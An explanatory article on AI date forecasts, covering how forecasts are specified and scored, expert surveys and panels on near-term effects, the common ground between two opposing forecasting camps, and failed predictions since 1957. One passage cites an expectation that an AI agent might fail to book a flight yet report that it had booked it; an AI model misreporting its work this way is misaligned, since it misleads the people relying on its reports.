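# What Experts Agree On About Near-Term AI, and How Reliable Forecasts of AI Dates Have Been

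## What an AI date forecast says and how it is checked

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect, such as doing most office work as well as people do it. Researchers have published such dates since the 1950s. Company leaders, economists and professional forecasters now publish them too, and governments and investors plan around them. People who study AI agree on a fair amount about the next few years, but their dates for larger milestones differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasting methods for RAND, a US policy research organisation. Prediction markets and models of computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, while the largest survey of AI researchers had a middle date of 2047.

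Many famous AI forecasts gave dates that were too early, but most forecasts scored since 2021 gave dates that were too late, so the past record offers no simple correction. To tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one, readers need to know what a complete forecast contains and how people score it.

### The parts of a forecast

A checkable forecast has an event, rules for deciding whether the event has happened (its resolution criteria), and a spread of probability over dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026, includes all three. The event was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI about as able as people across most mental work. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly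 non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey's own panel decides by vote whether such a system exists, and more than half must agree that it does.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. Multiplying one group median by another is rough, but it is close enough to show how much difference the condition makes. The institute's heading for the result gives 2050 without the condition.

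News headlines leave out far more. InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian story whose title means "AGI may appear by 2030", reported a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had given a date of around 2030, plus or minus a year. That range leaves a good chance that AGI arrives after 2030, which the headline omits. A reader of "AGI by 2030" also can't tell whether the speaker thinks the odds are 55% or 95%, or what evidence would settle the matter at the end of 2030.

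Some forecasters leave those parts out themselves. Among the nine open forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of an annual review of the field, one reads in full "AGI 2027." Another is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents, and anyone can check whether such a rule exists. The editors grade their old predictions and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But they attached no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret. It would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties.

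Even a detailed description of a predicted AI system may not settle what would count as the forecast coming true. The AI company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which it describes as more skilled than the most capable people, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found it unclear how much of this description a system must match for the prediction to come true.

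A bet forces people to specify what they are predicting, by when, and who will judge the result. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, turns a general disagreement about AI progress into a bet with ten tasks, a deadline and a panel of judges. If AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus, a sceptic, gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage, a policy researcher, gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so the odds can be read as a probability. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning.

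### Medians, quartiles and two kinds of spread

One person's median forecast is the date that person thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. The quartiles are the dates by which the person thinks the event has a 25% and a 75% chance of having happened. A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and its interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers. A narrow interquartile range means that the group agrees, though its members may still be unsure of their forecasts.

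In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined individual forecasts into a group forecast. They asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, such as the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. On the average curve, machines had a 10% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, though newspapers tend to print only the 2047 date.

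Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same answers and recommended quoting two points on the curve instead of the single median year. The analysis combined questions about tasks with questions about whole occupations, which pushes the dates later, and gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is the uncertainty of a typical expert. Experts also disagree with each other, and the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in their experts' forecasts.

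### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that gives probabilities for several dates can be checked long before the last date. If someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, anyone can score the first probability on 1 January 2027.

The usual score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. The modern version is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Brier's original version adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so its scores are twice as large. In the modern version, a 10% forecast for an event that happens scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81,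 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Claiming certainty gives 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

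On a single question, though, the difference between 0.81 and 0.25 means very little. A forecaster who correctly gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one happen, and that forecast can then look like a mistake even though the 10% was right.

Twenty such questions make it easier to judge a forecaster. If two of the events happen, the forecaster who said 10% every time has an average score of 0.09, and a rival who said 50% averages 0.25. If ten happen, the first forecaster averages 0.41 and does much worse than the rival. Under the 10% forecasts, the chance of ten or more events was less than one in 100,000, so bad luck is no longer a plausible excuse. AI milestones are related, however, and a single strong generation of models can bring in several at once, so twenty AI questions carry less information than twenty independent ones.

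Forecasts on many questions can also be checked for calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier did this with 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of those at 80% or higher. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were much too confident when they gave rain a high chance. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who says 30% every day where it rains three days in ten is perfectly calibrated without telling one day from another. On a set of ten forecasts in Brier's paper, that strategy gets a Brier score of 0.21 in the modern form, worse than the real forecasts' score of about 0.10.

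AI forecasting is short of such data. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, examined 32 milestones, but at the checking date only seven of them counted as 50% forecasts and one as a 90% forecast. One forecast is too few to judge calibration at the high end. Deciding the outcomes also required some judgement. Respondents had estimated when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a top laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to, and laboratories do not publish everything they could do. Levermore counted ten milestones as met but thought that anything from seven to fifteen was defensible. Nobody has a scored record on AGI, whose date people care about most, and Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well on near questions also do well on distant ones.

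### Who makes the forecasts

Surveys collect answers from many researchers at one time. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. They warn that these respondents know the technology but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

An expert panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the AGI forecast above, has surveyed scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers since 2025.

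Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on world events. LEAP includes some, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had them debate subject experts. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion.

On prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can enter a probability, and the site combines the entries into one forecast. These forecasts change quickly with the news and have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions, but that record is little evidence of how accurate they are on questions that will stay open for decades.

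Mathematical models derive a date from quantities people can measure or guess. For example, Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" (2020) projected when affordable computing power would match estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median of about 2050. Other models extend a trend in test results or simulate AI speeding up AI research.

Finally, individuals make public statements, which get most of the attention and seldom include probabilities. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. Laboratory heads see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also raise money based on what those systems might become.

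### Benchmarks, time horizons, HLMI and AGI

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. It is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer show which system is better. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the best models' scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, while human experts score roughly 90%. Scores also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports both ARC-AGI-3 scores and notes that the benchmark's makers do not regard saturation as proof of AGI.

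A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person, not the time the system runs. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. This means the model succeeds about four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

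The ESPAI survey uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding jobs such as jury service that depend on the worker being human. This is stricter than the standard in an earlier survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes as requiring only a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI differently, to mean AI that beats people at every cognitive task, with no physical work included.

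AGI is defined even more loosely. OpenAI's charter ties it to "most economically valuable work", while LEAP's definition uses the percentiles and cost limit given earlier. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates its arrival to the first language models. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadly agreed. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Because people can't agree on whether AGI is already here, a forecast that gives only a date for it can't be checked.

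### Ability, use and social effect

Even when their terms are defined, forecasts often fail to distinguish between three events that may happen years apart. Sarma and colleagues separate when a system with some ability first exists, when people widely use it in products and ordinary work, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. For example, a system that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist may exist in a laboratory in one year, enter routine use in most hospitals some years later, and change how many radiologists a country trains later still.

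Technical researchers usually forecast the first of these, and economists usually forecast the last. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, one person predicts AGI by 2030, another predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both are right.

A question's wording normally shows which event is being forecast. ESPAI told its respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so its HLMI date concerns ability alone. LEAP's AGI must also be on sale, which comes slightly later, but nobody needs to have bought it. LEAP also asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, and the experts gave an average 35% chance that it will be on the scale of electricity's. If doctors at a hospital still read its X-rays in 2031, that is evidence against a forecast that AI would be widely used by 2030, but not against a forecast that AI would be able to do the work by then.

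## What experts agree on for the next few years

Experts agree on a forecast when groups that usually see AI differently, such as economists and employees of AI companies, give similar medians and the interquartile range within each group is narrow. Similar medians alone are weak evidence of agreement, because the members of each group can still disagree by decades. A narrow range within one group isn't enough either, since its members may read the same papers and make the same mistakes.

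There is no fixed rule for how narrow the range has to be, but one practical test is whether people who believed the low answers would make the same plans as people who believed the high ones. If a quarter of experts expect AI's electricity use to rise fivefold or less, and another quarter expect tenfold or more, a grid operator has to build either way. But the median forecast for office jobs is not much help to a student choosing a career if a quarter of experts expect those jobs to shrink and another quarter expect healthy growth.

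### How LEAP collects its forecasts

Much of the evidence comes from LEAP, which began in June 2025. By the time Murphy and colleagues published the first results that November, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers wanted people a government would be likely to consult, so they drew on lists of highly cited AI authors, contributors to leading models, prominent economists and staff of policy institutes. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

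Each monthly survey has five or six questions, and panellists give written reasons as well as numbers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. For questions about quantities, panellists usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The organisers pay prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules of the same family as Brier's. They also ask the same people some questions again months later, so a change in the answers can't come from a change in who was asked.

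The panel still has a selection problem. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists took part. About 28% of those who answered had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invitees but only 8% of the respondents. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, the overall results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for views that made people more likely to join if those views are unrelated to age, employer or the other traits that the organisers recorded.

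The finding that disagreement between experts makes up about half of all variation rests on a standard piece of statistics. The organisers fit a probability curve to each expert's three numbers and mix all the curves together. The variance of the mixture, a measure of its spread, then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's own variance is 10² = 100. Both means are 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 200, close to the 51% that the organisers found across LEAP's questions. A journalist who interviews one expert and reports that expert's full range still leaves out about half of the variation in expert opinion.

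Differences between professions were small, and most of the disagreement was among members of the same profession. Murphy and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. With 60 to 120 people in each group, the survey could have missed modest gaps, but it would probably have detected the large ones people tend to assume, such as engineers being much more optimistic than economists.

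### Work, electricity and companionship

Experts agree that the use of generative AI at work will grow a great deal, but their estimates of how much differ by a factor of three. The median expert expected it to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%. The public's median was 10%. Respondents were shown a current figure of 2%, so even the low answers implied a large rise. In a later version of the study behind that figure, the estimate for November 2024 was 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%, so some panellists may have started from too low a base.

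The experts agree more about electricity. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% in 2040. About three quarters expected at least 5% in 2030, roughly a fivefold rise. The median forecast of 7% is about one and a half times the share that all US data centres were using when the panel answered.

The groups surveyed in LEAP come closest to full agreement in their forecasts of data-centre construction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters gave 86 and the public 83, and all three figures fall within the International Energy Agency's projected range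 of 62 to 108. Companies plan these sites years ahead, which probably makes them easier to forecast than how people will use the computing power.

Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 15% of adults in 2030 to use AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship, up from 6% at the time of the survey. The forecast for 2040 was 30%. The definition covers much more than romantic chatbots, and someone who talks through a bad day with a general assistant would count. This behaviour is harder to measure, partly because the results will depend on what people are willing to tell a survey.

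The experts expected junior hiring to stay close to its current, unusually low level. People with up to a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% and reach 7.8% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters expected 10% by then. Some panellists blamed AI for the weak hiring and others blamed the wider economy, so the forecast is not an estimate of how many junior jobs AI will remove.

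Experts disagree about whether white-collar employment as a whole will grow or shrink. The median forecast in Murphy and colleagues was growth of 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The interquartile range ran from a fall of 4% to a rise of 5%, so at least a quarter of the panel expected fewer such jobs in 2030 than in 2025, while another quarter expected growth of at least 5%.

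### The size of the effect by 2040

LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans.

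Panellists answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the second round, experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The total is a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's. Superforecasters gave nearly the same chances (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while members of the public expected a smaller effect.

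| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages come from people who answered both times. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, mostly because superforecasters raised their estimates. In 2025, superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and by 2026 they most often picked "technology of the century". The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

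About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. The small average rise therefore combines large moves in both directions, which suggests that many people aren't firmly committed to their forecasts. Placing AI on the scale also requires judgement, and in 2040 people may still disagree about whether it is more like electricity or the credit card.

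### Growth and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the US public, and also found surface agreement with disagreement underneath. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. The median respondent in every group also expected the share of people in the labour force to decline slightly, about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway.

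These numbers are modest, though they come from people who expect a lot of technical progress. The survey described three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI matches the cost and reliability of people today. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance that either the moderate or the rapid scenario would happen.

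Economists stayed near the trend in their forecasts, citing the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the likely response of governments. Even when Karger and colleagues told them to assume rapid progress, they forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. Over twenty years that would make the economy about a fifth larger than 2.5% growth would, a large gain but one with precedent. In that scenario they also expected labour-force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Respondents across the expert groups attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

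Economists' forecasts were fairly close together when they predicted what they actually expected to happen, but varied widely when they had to assume rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues traced most of the long-run disagreement among experts to differing views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less to how soon it would arrive, so two economists who agreed on AI timelines could still disagree widely about jobs.

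Economic models support a wide range of forecasts. In one model that Karger and colleagues review, AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. In another, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. The shared forecast of 2.5% is best read as agreement that the near future will look fairly ordinary, among forecasters who disagree widely about what would happen if it did not.

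### What two opposing camps agreed on

Two widely read works from April 2025 give very different accounts of AI's future. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming far more capable than people. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. With the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft, they published their shared expectations that November in Asterisk, as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

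They disagree about what happens later. AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI can do all of AI research, while Kapoor and Narayanan think the need to learn from the real world will hold it back. Until then, both theories predict much the same events. Their agreement is therefore informative about the near term, but if the predictions come true, that will do little to show which theory is right.

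Most of the forecasts have held up so far. Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat expert humans on all the main tests that the leading laboratories then reported. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Even ARC-AGI-3, which the statement listed as a possible but more surprising case, is close to saturation under the more generous of its two set-ups.

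The camps disagree about how much to infer from such scores. Kapoor and Narayanan think the tests have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. They think a system could fix every bug in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between test scores and useful work but think it is smaller. They treat some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

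Both camps also expected AI to keep failing at things people find easy. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They meant that it might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had booked the flight, not that it might choose an inconvenient departure time. A system that does well on average can still fail in ways that no travel agent would.

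That expectation covers another three years, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Decoder reports that a model good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Later models may well read clocks better, but the expectation is about reliability across a long list of unusual errors, and fixing one famous weakness does little about the rest.

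Their forecast about the pace of research is harder to judge. In Asterisk they expected AI to speed up AI research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so", because automating one part of the work would leave another part as the bottleneck. By strong AGI they meant systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. A year later METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty.

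Taken at face value, those figures mean that AI added about 0.8 of a year's progress to a single year at one company. Some people would call that dramatic. The joint statement's prediction sounded clear in 2025, but it gave no number that would settle whether it had come true, so neither camp has to concede. Outsiders also can't easily check the 0.8 figure, because Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

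The shared expectation that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 has plainly failed. In September 2026, more than two years before that date, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The result also counts against the shared view that AI would not work on its own for long periods. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check a new drug. The forecast may hold up better in sciences that depend on slow experiments, but it made no exception for mathematics.

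The camps also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 camp considered it a close call. At the time, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. They have since changed their dates and no longer hold the 2029 view, so the camps now disagree on this point. Strong AGI could still fail to arrive before 2029, but the joint statement is no longer evidence that both camps expect that.

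Academic researchers have also become more reluctant to name things AI won't do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher who attended a safety event that October, reports that it is now hard to find concrete tasks that colleagues are confident AI won't be able to do for a long time. Some of these colleagues say AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet go on living as before. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it fits the failed science forecast and suggests that agreement about what AI can't do goes out of date faster than agreement about how widely people will use it.

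In the joint statement, both camps also expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and LEAP's answers on the Richter scale are consistent with this. Both camps agreed that no one had solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions. They wanted people to treat any AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

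Nothing in 2026 has overturned the view that alignment is unsolved. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote of a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. People choose whether to sign such statements, so the number doesn't show what the average employee thinks. But the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who would be well placed to know if their companies had solved the problem.

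The camps also asked that information about AI-driven progress reach the public quickly, because they thought rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous. Anthropic's redactions are an early test of that principle. The company let an outside evaluator see the evidence, which is more than the law generally requires, but the public can't see the part that mattered most to the estimate.

### Risk and government

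Experts agree more on the chance of serious accidents than on most economic questions. In a LEAP survey from May and June, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's median was 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 31% chance by that year. The causes panellists named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

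The median expert and the median superforecaster also both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government took a very similar step when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already public, so the forecast remains open.

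Foreign policy specialists have little confidence that governments will keep up with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80% expected the world's rules for AI in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than coherent. Only 5% thought that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. These views are better informed about governments than about the technology, since 17% of those who named their field worked in AI or computer science research.

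The same respondents split over who will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. About 46% expected only a few countries or companies to have the ability, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose a score from 40 to 60 on a scale of 100, so a median near the middle would describe few respondents' views. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* offers a likely reason. Some people expect better AI to keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford, while others expect new methods to make advanced AI cheap.

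Answers also differed a good deal by age. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected the technology to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. A small majority of all respondents expected it to spread widely, but the oldest group made up 41% of those who gave their age, and most of a younger panel would probably have expected concentration.

Other surveys from 2026 found widespread concern about catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the US national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in exchange for American leadership in AI. The full results, in the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, come from 111 people. MIT Sloan describes a study of 272 international experts that found catastrophic risks far above the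 thresholds that safety regulators usually accept.

AI researchers are less united on what to do about the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That majority is striking in a profession that builds the technology, but it falls well short of consensus. People who think the risk is too high can still disagree about whether a pause would reduce it.

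The table sorts the main forecasts by where they stood in December 2026.

| Status | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and standing | AI's use at work and its share of US electricity rise several-fold by 2030 | Experts agree on a large rise but differ on its size |
| Agreed and standing | Most existing benchmarks saturate by 2027 or 2028 | Already true of several |
| Agreed and standing | AI may still fail at simple real-world tasks in 2029 | Open |
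| Agreed and standing | AI matters at least as much as the internet, and alignment is unsolved | Later surveys and statements support both |
| Agreed and overtaken | AI cannot discover new science independently by early 2029 | Failed in mathematics in 2026 |
| Agreed and overtaken | Strong AGI is unlikely before 2029 | The AI 2027 authors no longer hold this view |
| Not agreed | White-collar employment in 2030 | Middle half of experts: from a 4% fall to a 5% rise |
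| Not agreed | Economic effects of rapid AI progress | The main source of experts' long-run disagreement |
| Not agreed | How many countries and companies can build the most advanced AI in 2035 | 46% expect a few, 54% expect dozens |

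## Public predictions by researchers and company leaders, 1957 to 2026

Large surveys and panels are a recent source of predictions about when AI will reach particular milestones. For most of the field's history, individual researchers made these predictions in talks, books and interviews, and people mostly remember the ones that failed.

The most famous set of predictions dates from 14 November 1957, when Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to American operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and the two had already helped write a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; critics would accept computer-written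 music as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

None of these predictions had clearly come true by November 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) takes this as a sign that the problems were harder than the two men thought. The theorem came either 29 or 59 years late, depending on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and the Navier–Stokes solution of 2026 is important by any standard. The music prediction is almost impossible to score because the two men named no critics and no standard. Most theories in psychology still aren't computer programs.

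A year after Deep Blue's win, Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed where the chess prediction had first appeared in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right about what computers would eventually do in chess and mathematics, but the dates in his address were decades too early.

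### The dates that followed

Quotations from this period often circulate without their context. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to many of the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The table lists the best-known dated predictions after 1957. I. J. Good was a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, and Marvin Minsky co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hans Moravec is a roboticist, Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and novelist, and Ray Kurzweil is an inventor.

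| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Mid-1990s | Missed |
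| Minsky, as quoted in 1970 | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers with enough computing power for human-level AI | 2010 | The computing power arrived, the AI did not |
| Vinge, 1993 | "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years | 2023 | Missed on most readings |
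| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |

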